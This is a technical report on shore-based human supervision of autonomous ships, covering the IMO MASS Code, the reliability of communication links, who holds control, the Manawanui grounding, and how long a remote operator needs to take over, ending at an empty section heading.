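# Human supervision of autonomous ships and what it demands of human-machine interaction

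## Autonomous ships supervised from shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Under IMO's May 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a ship qualifies when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do. Autopilots, which ships have had for about a century, and similar automation do not make a ship autonomous in IMO's sense.

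In many designs, known as supervised autonomy, the ship runs itself while a person, usually ashore, watches and steps in when needed. The person ashore is called a remote operator and works in a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which staff can operate some or all of its functions. When the software cannot handle a situation, the operator has to take control. The takeover is the period from the first alert to the operator's effective action.

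Shipowners have several reasons to want autonomous ships supervised from shore. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, lists smaller ships that use less energy, one bridge crew for more than one ship, and working hours that fit family life. Recruitment is another reason, as a 2021 industry report estimated that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. So is safety, as the Japanese shipping company NYK (2025) attributes nearly 70% of accidents during voyages to human error. Relying on a human to step in does not eliminate human error, but it changes where and when the error can happen.

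### An uneventful voyage

The Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship, carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn in southern Norway to the deep-sea harbour at Brevik. The trip is 11 nautical miles and takes about an hour, according to the fertiliser company Yara, and in March 2023 the ship first made it fully autonomously, with humans supervising. Aasen reports in *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland* that the ship handles most operations itself and a control centre on land monitors them.

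IMO splits a control action into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. On an autonomous passage, software does all four. It takes in radar echoes, camera images and the ship's position, and works out what is nearby and where those objects are heading. It then picks a course and speed that keep the ship clear of other traffic and the shore, and sends orders to the propulsion and steering. It repeats this until the ship is alongside.

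The ship sends its sensor data ashore. Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, describe a link made up of several channels. Satellites cover the long distances, and near the coast, VHF radio, 5G networks and the Automatic Identification System (transponder signals that broadcast a ship's identity and position) can supplement them. Commands travel back to the ship over the same link, but there should be few of them on a quiet trip.

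The operator mostly watches. In the system that SINTEF and the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime are developing, the crew ashore see only the most critical information during normal operations, so they can watch several ships. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts them and the screens switch to a full overview of that ship. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026) describes a Japanese shore centre that analyses the weather and monitors the ship's equipment for abnormalities. An operator may do this work correctly for a whole voyage without having to intervene.

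Watching an autonomous ship still involves work. Under the Code, remote operators should be able to understand and interpret the information the system provides, supervise the system, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. On an uneventful voyage, they interpret the information and perhaps verify some decisions, while staying ready to intervene.

### Who, or what, is steering

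Supervised autonomy differs from remote control, in which a human away from the ship steers it or commands its functions directly. For example, Kongsberg Maritime built Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed, to work without a crew, under remote control from an operations centre in Horten. When the person ashore looks away, nobody is steering a remotely controlled ship, whereas a ship under supervised autonomy continues to navigate unsupervised. A supervisor can therefore look away more often than a remote operator, but will also know less about the situation on returning to it.

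Xiang and colleagues report that ships with decision support, where software advises a crew on the bridge, are already in ordinary service. NYK's navigation system goes further by avoiding collisions and groundings automatically, under the supervision of the crew on board. That crew can look out of the window and feel the ship move, while a remote operator has only the sensor data sent over the link.

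If humans had no role, software would make every decision with nobody on standby. Xiang and colleagues consider fully autonomous ships unlikely in the short term. IMO does not plan for ships without human oversight either. The Code is based on the premise that operation without any human interaction has limitations, and it makes a human master responsible for the ship in every mode.

A single voyage can include more than one of these arrangements. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the classification society ABS and three Korean companies agreed to study a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only under specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. The bridge would be crewed as usual for the rest of the voyage.

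### From four degrees to modes of operation

IMO's first attempt to sort all this out was a scale of four degrees of autonomy, which its Maritime Safety Committee approved in 2018:

- **Degree one:** seafarers on board operate the ship, with automated processes and decision support to help them.
- **Degree two:** people at another location control the ship, and seafarers remain on board.
- **Degree three:** people at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
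- **Degree four:** the ship is fully autonomous, and its operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Supervised autonomy does not fit clearly on this scale, because a ship that navigates by itself while a human watches has features of both degree three and degree four. Xiang and colleagues put it at degree three, which they describe as remote operators continuously monitoring the ship and taking control when necessary. But IMO's label for degree three was a "remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board", which suggests that someone ashore steers it.

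The scale also gives each ship a single degree, which doesn't describe ships well when some jobs are done from shore and others on board. On the Yara Birkeland in 2026, for example, the chief engineer works from shore while a bridge team on board looks after navigation.

The 2026 Code instead describes a ship's operation function by function. IMO defines a mode of operation as the condition under which the ship's functions are operated, whether autonomously or remotely, and with or without persons on board. The description of each mode should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agents (humans or software) perform them, which agents supervise, and where the agents are. For the Yara Birkeland, such a description could place the engineer ashore and the navigator on the bridge without combining the two into one overall rating. The mode may change between phases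 of a voyage, as on the ore carrier, provided that the procedure and criteria for the change are set out in the concept of operations, the document that describes the ship's characteristics. The same approval file covers the ship's operational envelope (its capabilities and limitations) and the fallback states it enters when it cannot stay within that envelope.

This scheme is more useful for studying supervision because it raises the question of who is watching which function and from where, which the four degrees leave open.

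### A code that does not yet bind

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. It applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, and to their ROCs, where the national maritime administration judges that complying with other rules is impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which include many of the small uncrewed vessels now in use.

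The Code is non-mandatory and its provisions use "should", but its drafters wrote it with a later binding version in mind. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out the timetable. Governments and industry first try the Code out and report back during an experience-building phase. Work on the mandatory version follows in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

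The 2032 date may be optimistic. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, several delegations called it unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group on the Code conceded that the schedule was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, with room to revisit it. The group also ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase, so that task passed to the Committee's next session. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of early December there is no outcome to report.

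Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, but the Committee postponed the matter to the experience-building phase. Detailed guidance on training, certification and watchkeeping for remote crews will also come in that phase, and mandatory standards will follow. The Cook Islands complained that the draft gave the human element too little consideration. The adopted text contains general provisions on human oversight and human-centred design, but it lacks much of the detail an operations centre would need.

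### Ships under supervision in 2026

In Norway, Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, supervises three electric vessels from one centre: the Yara Birkeland and the grocery group ASKO's Marit and Therese. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that approval for shore-based operation of one vessel came in July 2025, that Massterly could move to two vessels per operator in October, and that a trial with three began in February 2026.

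Only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore so far. Kongsberg Maritime describes it as monitoring and controlling systems such as power management, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk. During the three-ship trial, the operator in the centre worked with bridge teams on board the vessels. By mid-2026, SINTEF reported, three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, and the next goals were approval to move the navigator and then the captain ashore. The Marit's builders intended it to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board, but while it awaited final approval it carried two people who could take control if necessary.

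Japan has gone further with navigation. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds the country's MEGURI2040 autonomous ship project, reports that four ships passed inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026: the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries vehicles and trailers. All but the Mikage, which did not pass until 25 March, had entered commercial operation by late March. In May the foundation told IMO that two shore centres, one fixed and one mobile, were supporting all four ships in commercial operation. *Nippon.com*'s *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that the centre at Nishinomiya had already supported two ships at once on 27 March, when the Genbu was docking in Tokyo and the ferry was under way in the Seto Inland Sea.

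The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* describes the Genbu's navigation as "Level 4-equivalent", meaning fully automated voyages without human intervention in designated waters. The scale differs from the IMO's and has a fifth level, for a vessel that can pilot itself anywhere under all conditions. A ship with a high level of automation can still have a crew, as the Olympia Dream Seto does. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* reports that this crew needed time to become familiar with the system. Making half of Japan's coastal fleet crewless remains a goal for 2040.

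Some vessels operate with nobody on board, mostly in offshore work. Reach Remote 1 operates hundreds of kilometres from land without a crew, and in March 2026 its operator, Reach Subsea (2026), expected three contracts from the energy company Equinor to fill most of its capacity for the second and third quarters of the year. The vessel is remotely controlled, however. The survey company Ocean Infinity comes closer to supervised autonomy with its coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Its executive Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, writes that several vessels can work at once under an onshore control centre, whose operators monitor them and "intervene when required". This is the company's description of its own service, and surveillance craft differ greatly from a loaded container ship in a busy strait.

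### The claim about interaction

Once no one is on board to make up for a late alert or a confusing screen ashore, the ship depends on the exchange between its software and the remote operator. In October 2025, Xiang and colleagues wrote more generally that what they call the "autonomous system + human supervision" model places high demands on the efficiency and stability of human-machine interaction.

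They also argued that efficient cooperation between human and machine directly affects the autonomous system's functional stability, which is its ability to keep performing its functions or to degrade predictably and safely (not the ship's resistance to capsizing). It also affects operational transparency, or how far the operator can see what the system perceives, what it is doing and why, and what it will do next. They considered this cooperation crucial to how quickly and safely the operator responds when taking control.

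Xiang and colleagues made this claim in the introduction to a literature review, as a reason for doing the review, and ran no experiment to test it. They searched two academic databases for English-language work on autonomous ships and human-machine interaction from 2012 to February 2025, found 143 records, and analysed the 81 publications that remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant items. Such a review can show what researchers have studied and where they see problems, but it cannot by itself show how much a better interface would improve a takeover.

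They cite two earlier works in support, both of which are also reviews. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on situational awareness, collision avoidance and human trust, and argued that effective interaction is necessary when humans are on board or involved in managing safety. *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* (Veitch and Alsos, 2022) examined 42 studies of human supervision and control, and concluded that operators have an active role in safety "above and beyond a backup role".

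Veitch and Alsos's conclusion gives the claim some support. If operators contribute to safety all the time, and not only after an alarm, then the exchange between ship and shore has to work all the time too. It is less clear why the quality of that exchange should affect the stability of the software itself, which is the most surprising part of Xiang and colleagues' claim. They also give no measure for "efficient" or "stable", so neither a designer nor an inspector can tell whether a given ship and its operations centre meet the demand.

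## What efficient and stable interaction means

Testing Xiang and colleagues' claim requires definitions of "efficient" and "stable" interaction. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, one of the reviews they cite, defines efficiency as the good use of a voyage's resources, such as time and fuel. A ship could meet that standard even while its operator struggled with the controls. This report therefore uses the two working definitions below, which do not come from Xiang and colleagues.

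**Interaction efficiency** is how little time and effort the operator needs to understand the situation and act correctly. Researchers can measure it by the operator's reaction time, the share of interventions that were correct, and workload, which operators usually rate themselves. These measures belong together because an operator can react quickly by guessing.

**Interaction stability** is how well the exchange between operator and ship keeps working when links degrade, modes change or demands pile up. The simplest measure is link availability, the share of time that the connection is good enough for the task, but this covers only the link. A fuller test would repeat the efficiency measurements under bad conditions to measure the decline, and would include a count of how often operators were wrong about the ship's mode or who had control.

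A system can be efficient without being stable. For example, a control room might rely on live video from cameras on every side of the ship. With plenty of bandwidth, an operator could take in the scene in a few seconds. If the ship sailed behind an island and lost most of its bandwidth, the video would freeze and the operator would have little other information. A plain chart showing the ship's position, nearby vessels and planned course might take longer to interpret, but it needs so little data that it would probably keep working.

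### From the ship's sensors to the operator and back

Everything a remote operator knows about the ship, and every order the operator gives, passes through a chain of steps:

1. **Sensors:** cameras, radar, position receivers and engine sensors collect data on board.
2. **Compression:** a computer on the ship shrinks the data, above all the video, which would otherwise overwhelm most links.
3. **Channel:** a satellite or a land-based network carries the data ashore.
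4. **Display:** a computer in the ROC decodes the data and shows the result, which is by then slightly out of date.
5. **Command:** if the operator intervenes, the order travels back to the ship.
6. **Confirmation:** the ship reports that it has received the order and, ideally, what its rudder or thrusters then did.

The last step combines two messages. A ship can acknowledge an order that it doesn't carry out, so an operator who sees only the acknowledgement may believe the ship is turning when it isn't.

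The channel can delay data, lose it, or lack the capacity to carry it. These problems often occur together, but they affect the operator differently and need different remedies.

### Delay

Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, measured the delay in a harbour, where cranes and dry docks interfere with radio signals. They fitted a test boat with four cameras and connected it to a control station over two commercial mobile networks. On the 5G network, a command took about 0.28 seconds on average to reach the boat and the reply took about 0.05 seconds. On the other network, which used older LTE technology, the command took 0.63 seconds. These delays were within the limits of 1 second for control and 2.5 seconds for video that Bokern and colleagues took from the classification society Bureau Veritas.

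Averages can hide the moments that matter most, though. In *FjordLink*, Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) compared the Starlink satellite network with 5G services from two operators, using more than 500,000 measurements collected over four months from a research vessel in the Kiel Fjord in Germany. The 99th percentile in the table is the delay that only one measurement in a hundred exceeded.

| Link | Median round trip, under way | 99th percentile, under way | 99th percentile, in port | Mean upload speed, under way |
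|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | 82 ms | 107 ms | 36 Mbit/s |
| 5G (Deutsche Telekom) | 38 ms | 450 ms | 185 ms | 49 Mbit/s |
| 5G (Vodafone) | 41 ms | 1,376 ms | 118 ms | 41 Mbit/s |

The three links have almost equal median delays, with 5G slightly faster. Once the vessel is moving, Starlink is far steadier at the 99th percentile, because the 5G services deteriorated towards the edge of their coverage. The Vodafone link's worst delays were more than ten times as long under way as in port, so testing it only at the quay would seriously mislead a shipowner.

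In *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017), Sasaki and Okazaki examined how much a delay matters to someone handling a ship, using a 49.9-metre Japanese training ship. A navigation officer on the bridge spoke helm orders, which software recognised and sent by satellite to a helmsman, who steered over the same link. For safety, the helmsman sat in another room on the ship. The delay was about 1.5 seconds in each direction, including the time for recognising and playing back speech.

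The task was to change course by 20 degrees. A ship keeps swinging after its rudder returns to the centre, so the officer has to order the rudder back before the turn is complete, then order a little opposite rudder to stop the swing. If those orders take effect late, the ship turns too far. With the plain remote system, the turn took 80 seconds and the ship overshot by 2.8 degrees, or 14%. With functions added to compensate for the delay, it took 60 seconds and overshot by 1 degree, or 5%.

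To compensate, a computer on the ship moved the rudder as soon as it recognised the order. The helmsman's own steering took effect once it was within one degree of that order. The improvement came from letting the ship act immediately while the remote helmsman caught up, which is closer to supervised autonomy than to remote control.

The experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because Sasaki and Okazaki show only one turn with each system and none with a helmsman steering normally. The officer could also see out of the bridge windows, whereas an operator ashore would see a delayed picture as well as send delayed orders, so the same link might cause more trouble.

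Still, a delay of a third of a second is short compared with a turn that lasts a minute, and nobody ashore needs to steer a supervised ship from moment to moment. Delay starts to matter when the operator takes over the steering, particularly close to a quay or another vessel.

### Lost data

In the harbour trial, the LTE network met the limits for delay but lost 15% to 24% of the video data, depending on the camera. The 5G network lost 3% to 5%. Compressed video mostly records what has changed since the previous frame, so one missing piece can spoil the picture until the next complete frame arrives. The operator may then see smears or a frozen image, even though the data that arrive are recent.

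The system can request missing data again, but this adds a delay. That is reasonable for an engine report or a new route, where completeness matters more than speed. It is less useful for live video, where the replacement may arrive too late.

Bokern and colleagues also ran the trial with two control stations connected at once. The second station barely changed the delay on 5G, but on LTE the connection failed altogether. They concluded that the system should rank its messages by importance, which existing guidelines already recommended but their own set-up did not yet do. Measuring only delay would have missed the problem, because the delay on LTE looked acceptable until the connection dropped out.

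### Reduced bandwidth

A remotely supervised ship needs more capacity for uploads than for downloads, because it sends video ashore and receives only short commands. Commercial networks favor downloads, since most people download far more than they upload. Denizer and colleagues aimed for 50 megabits per second in each direction, enough for several high-definition cameras. All the links easily reached this speed for downloads. For uploads under way, the Deutsche Telekom service nearly reached it, while Starlink averaged 36 megabits per second and varied a good deal.

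Starlink was therefore the worst link for sending video, even though its delay was the steadiest. Denizer and colleagues conclude that 5G can already support several cameras in coastal waters, but that a ship using Starlink would have to adjust its picture quality to the available capacity. Which link is more stable depends on whether the operator needs data quickly or in large amounts.

The software that sends the data matters too. A Starlink terminal switches to a new satellite about every 15 seconds, which can abruptly change the connection's capacity. Denizer and colleagues replayed their recordings with three standard methods for controlling how fast a computer sends data. In one example, two of the methods took almost 10 seconds to use the extra capacity after a switch. The third, BBR, adapted quickly and uploaded data about 18% faster overall, but resent more than ten times as much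 data on average.

When bandwidth falls, the ship has to send less data. It can reduce the video's sharpness, drop the least useful cameras, or fall back on the chart and a few essential readings. Designers need to make those choices in advance because an operator in the middle of a takeover has no time to choose which camera to switch off.

### What the MASS Code requires of the link

IMO's Code devotes a chapter to connectivity. It asks for a link that is adequate for safe operation, taking account of bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience and delay. Three of its provisions deal directly with stability:

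- **Single failures:** the link should keep its capacity if one part of the system fails.
- **Priorities:** a scheme set out in the concept of operations should rank the data, so that the most important get through when capacity falls.
- **Monitoring:** someone or something should check the link's performance against stated requirements, with measures ready for a poor or broken connection. These include entering a fallback state when necessary.

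5G and Starlink are independent links, but a ship with both meets the first provision only if Starlink can carry what the ship was sending over 5G. By the Kiel figures, a ship that routinely sent 49 megabits per second over 5G could not send that much over Starlink. Its owner would have to install more capacity or design the service to work within Starlink's limit.

The Code also says that the requirements should reflect the phase of the voyage and the mode of operation, which makes sense because a ship crossing open water under its own software depends less on the link than one that an operator is steering into port. Remote operators should also be able to see the status of the connection, so that they can tell a calm scene from a frozen image.

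The chapter gives no figures for maximum delay, acceptable data loss or minimum bandwidth. Each project has to propose its own and persuade the national administration that they are adequate. This is understandable in a code that covers many kinds of ship, but two ships could both comply even if their operators have very different connections.

### A copy of the ship's decision system ashore

Even a good link will sometimes drop out briefly. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe proposes bridging these gaps by running an exact copy of the ship's decision system in the ROC. Both systems would receive the same information, so they should reach the same decisions. If the link failed, the copy ashore would continue from its last data and show the operator what the ship was probably doing. It might also pick up some nearby traffic through coastal radio or other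 ships.

The copy might preserve the operator's understanding of the situation, so that the operator wouldn't have to start from nothing when the connection returned. It could not restore control, because commands could not reach the ship. Porathe says the system on board has to make the decisions alone during the interruption.

However, the two copies stay alike only while they have the same information. Suppose a small boat turns across the ship's path ten seconds after the link fails. The system on board detects the turn and slows the ship, but the copy ashore receives no data about the turn and shows the ship continuing at full speed. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute, so the position on the screen could soon be badly wrong. Worse, the operator might go on believing the simulated picture after the real one came back.

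Porathe acknowledges that the simulation will soon become obsolete, but gives no time limit. The proposal is desk research and was not tested on operators. It seems most useful for interruptions of a few seconds in light traffic. Even then, the screen would have to show clearly that the picture was simulated and how old the last real data was.

### Who has control

Interaction can also break down even when the connection works perfectly. The ship may receive contradictory steering orders if a person on the bridge and a person ashore both send them, or no orders if each thinks the other is in charge. Stable interaction therefore depends on a stable allocation of authority as well as on the connection.

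Under IMO's Code, control should be possible from only one location at a time. Both the ROC and the ship should clearly show which location has control, and operators should know which systems they can control. During a transfer of control, the two locations should be able to synchronise all the necessary information, and the ship should never be without control. The transfer should also work during an emergency or after a failure at the ROC, because people are most likely to need it then and will have little chance to prepare.

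The Code treats command, meaning the master's overall responsibility, in a similar way. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. A master who takes over command in a ROC should first have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship.

An override, by contrast, may have to happen at once. The Code defines it as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. For navigation, the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems being overridden, and able to give control immediately. Independence matters because the operator may be intervening after the navigation software has failed, when a stop command that depends on that software may not work.

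A shore-based override can be independent of the navigation software, but its commands still have to cross the link, so a ship that loses its connection also loses its remote override. Even when the link works, an operator who can take control in a second may need much longer to understand the situation and decide what to do next.

### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa while surveying the seabed, and it sank the next day. Although the Manawanui was a conventional crewed ship with no remote operator, its grounding is a useful test case for mode confusion, in which people believe a system is in one mode when it is in another.

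The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that rotate to push in different directions. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* report, the crew had switched between autopilot and manual steering several times in the preceding minutes. By about 18:13 the ship was in autopilot again, heading towards land. The inquiry reconstructed what followed from the ship's voyage data recorder:

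- **18:14:47:** the officer in charge tried to turn the ship to starboard. The thrusters did not follow, and the autopilot held its course.
- **18:15:57:** the officer reported having no steering to starboard, having already increased the power.
- **18:16:43:** the officer ordered the thrusters astern, but their actual angle did not match the order.
- **18:17:00:** the controls were at 100% power, with both thrusters still pushing the ship forward.
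- **18:17:59:** the ship hit the reef for the first time, at about 10.7 knots.
- **18:27:40:** the crew disengaged the autopilot and regained full control of the propulsion.

For the little over three minutes between the first failed turn and the grounding, the crew treated the problem as a breakdown. They tried a bow thruster, called for the anchors and tried to shut down the engines. None of this addressed the cause, which was that the ship was still in autopilot. Almost ten minutes after the grounding, someone asked whether to take it out of autopilot. A voice on the bridge recording then says "it was in auto and I didn't realise". ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reported that all 75 people on board evacuated safely.

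The inquiry found no evidence of a power loss or steering failure. The autopilot held its heading throughout, so it remained functionally stable even though the interaction between crew and ship had broken down. Reaction time would also have been a poor measure of that interaction, because the officer noticed the problem and responded within about a minute but took actions that could not work in the mode the ship was in.

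The New Zealand Defence Force report attributes the grounding directly to human error and lists twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision, procedures and haste, so the controls alone do not explain it. The navy had endorsed the officer in charge to operate that particular ship, but not the supervisor on the bridge or the captain. The standard first response to a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot. If the crew had done this, they would have solved the problem despite misdiagnosing it.

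A remote operator whose ship did not respond to a command would have more explanations to consider. The command might not have arrived, the operator's picture might be out of date, another control station might have authority, or the ship might be in a different mode. A clear indication of the mode and control location would quickly rule out some of these. So would a confirmation showing the ordered and actual thruster angles side by side, since on the Manawanui the two differed for more than three minutes before the ship ran aground.

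## How long a remote operator needs to take control

The crew of the Manawanui reacted quickly, but their actions could not have worked. A takeover ends only when the operator does something effective, so reaction time is only part of how long a takeover takes.

After a problem appears, seven things have to happen:

1. **Detection:** the ship's software recognises a fault, or a situation that it cannot handle.
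2. **Alert:** the ship sends a warning ashore and the ROC displays it.
3. **Noticing:** the operator turns to the right ship and the right screen.
4. **Awareness:** the operator works out what is around the ship, what condition it is in and what will happen next.
5. **Decision:** the operator chooses an action, which may be to leave the software in charge.
6. **Command:** the order travels to the ship.
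7. **Response:** the rudder or thrusters move and, some time later, the ship changes course or speed.

The takeover itself starts with the alert, but detection uses up the same time, so it belongs in the sum. The operator can prevent an accident only if:

time needed = detection + alert + noticing + awareness + decision + command + response ≤ time available

The time available runs from the moment the problem becomes detectable to the last moment at which an action would still work.

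Real takeovers don't always follow these steps in order. An operator who has been watching the ship closely may understand the situation before the alert sounds, while another may choose an action that doesn't work and lose time going back to the fourth step. Adding up the time for each step is still useful because it shows which steps take longest and which improvements would be worth making.

### Two ships meeting head-on

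Suppose an autonomous ship and another vessel are heading straight for each other at 12 knots each, and the danger first becomes detectable when they are one nautical mile (1,852 metres) apart. The gap closes at about 12.3 metres a second, so they will collide in about 150 seconds if neither turns. If the other vessel does nothing and the autonomous ship must turn by the time they are half a nautical mile apart to avoid a collision, the remote operator has about 75 seconds to take control and begin the turn.

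The automated steps take up little of this time. Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, measured how quickly software detected sensor faults on a research workboat in June 2026. During 40 runs through a channel and up to a berth, they introduced 16 faults, including satellite positioning errors, blocked cameras and radar clutter. The software detected all of them, after 3.17 seconds on average and 4.09 seconds at worst. These times are only for sensor faults, however, and software can track an oncoming ship perfectly well without recognising that it needs help to avoid it.

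Detection is harder still when the danger depends on what an object means. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a vessel on fire and a flag showing that a diver is in the water. Conventional collision-avoidance software deals with positions and movements, so it could plan a route that clears the flag but passes over the diver. In the paper's system, a fast monitor raises the alert, then a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, selects a cautious manoeuvre to allow more time. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds achieved most of the scene understanding of slower ones. If the alert depended on such a model, detection might take closer to 10 seconds than 3.

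Judging by Bokern and colleagues' harbour trial over 5G, a good link adds less than half a second of delay. That leaves most of the 75 seconds for the operator to act and the ship to turn.

### An operator already at the controls

Researchers have timed car drivers far more often than ship operators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of drivers taking over from automation, reports that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In one set of 1,143 takeovers, the means for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when another task had occupied them, especially a mentally demanding one. The review found no consensus on a takeover time that fits every situation.

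These figures are a poor guide to how long a remote ship operator needs. A driver is already in the vehicle, can see the road and may only need to brake. A remote operator may have been looking at another ship, sees only what the link transmits, and has to judge how several vessels will move over the next few minutes.

*Takeover time* (Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues, 2024) presents first experimental results on takeovers in highly automated inland vessels. Christensen and colleagues summarise the finding as takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Twenty seconds is a reasonable lower figure for a ship's operator but a bad one to design for, since real traffic is seldom that simple. A ship at 12 knots travels more than 120 metres in that time, which hardly matters in the open ocean but may be most of the available room in a canal.

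### When the person is not in the control room

An operator may be away from the controls when the alert sounds, most likely on a ship whose small onboard crew has no duty to monitor it constantly. In some engine rooms, the duty engineer already rests in a cabin until an alarm sounds.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to captain a ship, to estimate how long a remote operator would need to take control. They reasoned that an ordinary ship is already somewhat autonomous from the captain's point of view, because it runs without the captain until the officer of the watch calls. The captain then has to get to the bridge, find out what is wrong and perhaps take control. Of the 47, 38 had been called in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

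The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. The estimates had practically no correlation with the masters' experience.

Wróbel and colleagues also asked masters about particular incidents. In their most recent emergency, the masters took an average of 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful one, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available, about a fifth less. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call, and only learn how urgent it is once they get there.

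On these averages, masters had about five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases. That is encouraging, but an average can hide cases where a master had too little time. If one master needs two minutes and has twelve, while another needs four and has three, the average margin is four and a half minutes, but the second master is still a minute short. Collision avoidance was the most common subject of the most stressful calls, which Wróbel and colleagues read as a sign that watch officers may call too late.

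The survey relied on respondents' memories, only 37 people answered every question, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator ashore would not have to make. But a captain arriving on the bridge finds a colleague who has been watching the situation and can go on steering. On an autonomous ship, the software would have to alert the operator as early as a good watch officer calls the captain, then keep the ship safe while the operator works out what is happening.

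### Filling in the 75 seconds

The table applies these measurements to three versions of the head-on encounter. For an operator at the controls, Shyshova and colleagues' 20 seconds is taken to cover noticing, awareness and decision together. For an operator elsewhere on the ship, the table uses the masters' 2.9 minutes. The 60 seconds for a turn comes from Sasaki and Okazaki's 20-degree course change with delay compensation.

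| Case | Detection and link | Human steps | Turn | Time needed | Margin against 75 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the controls; the turn must start by half a mile | 4 s | 20 s | Already allowed for | 24 s | 51 s to spare |
| At the controls; the turn must be complete by half a mile | 4 s | 20 s | 60 s | 84 s | 9 s too late |
| Elsewhere on the ship; the turn must start by half a mile | 4 s | 174 s | Already allowed for | 178 s | 103 s too late |

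With the same reaction time, an operator can succeed or fail depending on how "last effective turn" is defined. If it means the ship must begin turning at half a mile, that distance already allows for the ship's slow response, which should not be counted again. If it means the ship must be on its new course by then, the turn takes most of the 75 seconds and leaves the operator about 11. A claim that an operator has 75 seconds to respond therefore means little unless the definition is also given.

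The operator's location matters even more. An operator called from elsewhere would still be gathering information when the ships collided, 150 seconds after the start. Removing the link delay would save only about a third of a second.

How early the danger becomes detectable may matter most, because it is the easiest of these factors to change. At this closing speed, the ships cover a nautical mile every 150 seconds, so the distance required is half a mile plus one mile for every 150 seconds needed. An operator at the controls who needs 24 seconds requires about 0.7 miles. The master who needs 178 seconds requires about 1.7 miles, and someone who needs the longest time given for an emergency in the survey would require 4.5 miles. Detecting the danger at two miles instead of one triples the time available, from 75 to 225 seconds.

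Radar can usually detect a large ship well beyond those distances. Recognising early which encounters will need a human is harder. Software that alerted the operator to every ship within five miles would be safe in principle, but most of those encounters would resolve without the operator's help, and the operator would soon learn to expect that.

Operators can also lose time by waiting for the system to recover by itself. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a procedure that gives the system a fixed window to do this after an alarm. The system evaluates possible routes and recommends one, while a backup operator assesses the situation and decides whether to take control. This could avoid many unnecessary interventions. But if the operator starts assessing the situation only after the window closes, a 20-second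 window uses more than a quarter of the 75 seconds. The operator should use the window to prepare.

A remote operator cannot take control if the link fails completely. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN therefore concluded that remotely navigated inland vessels must keep a competent operator in the wheelhouse to regain control in time, unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position or track.

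### Twenty seconds or sixty
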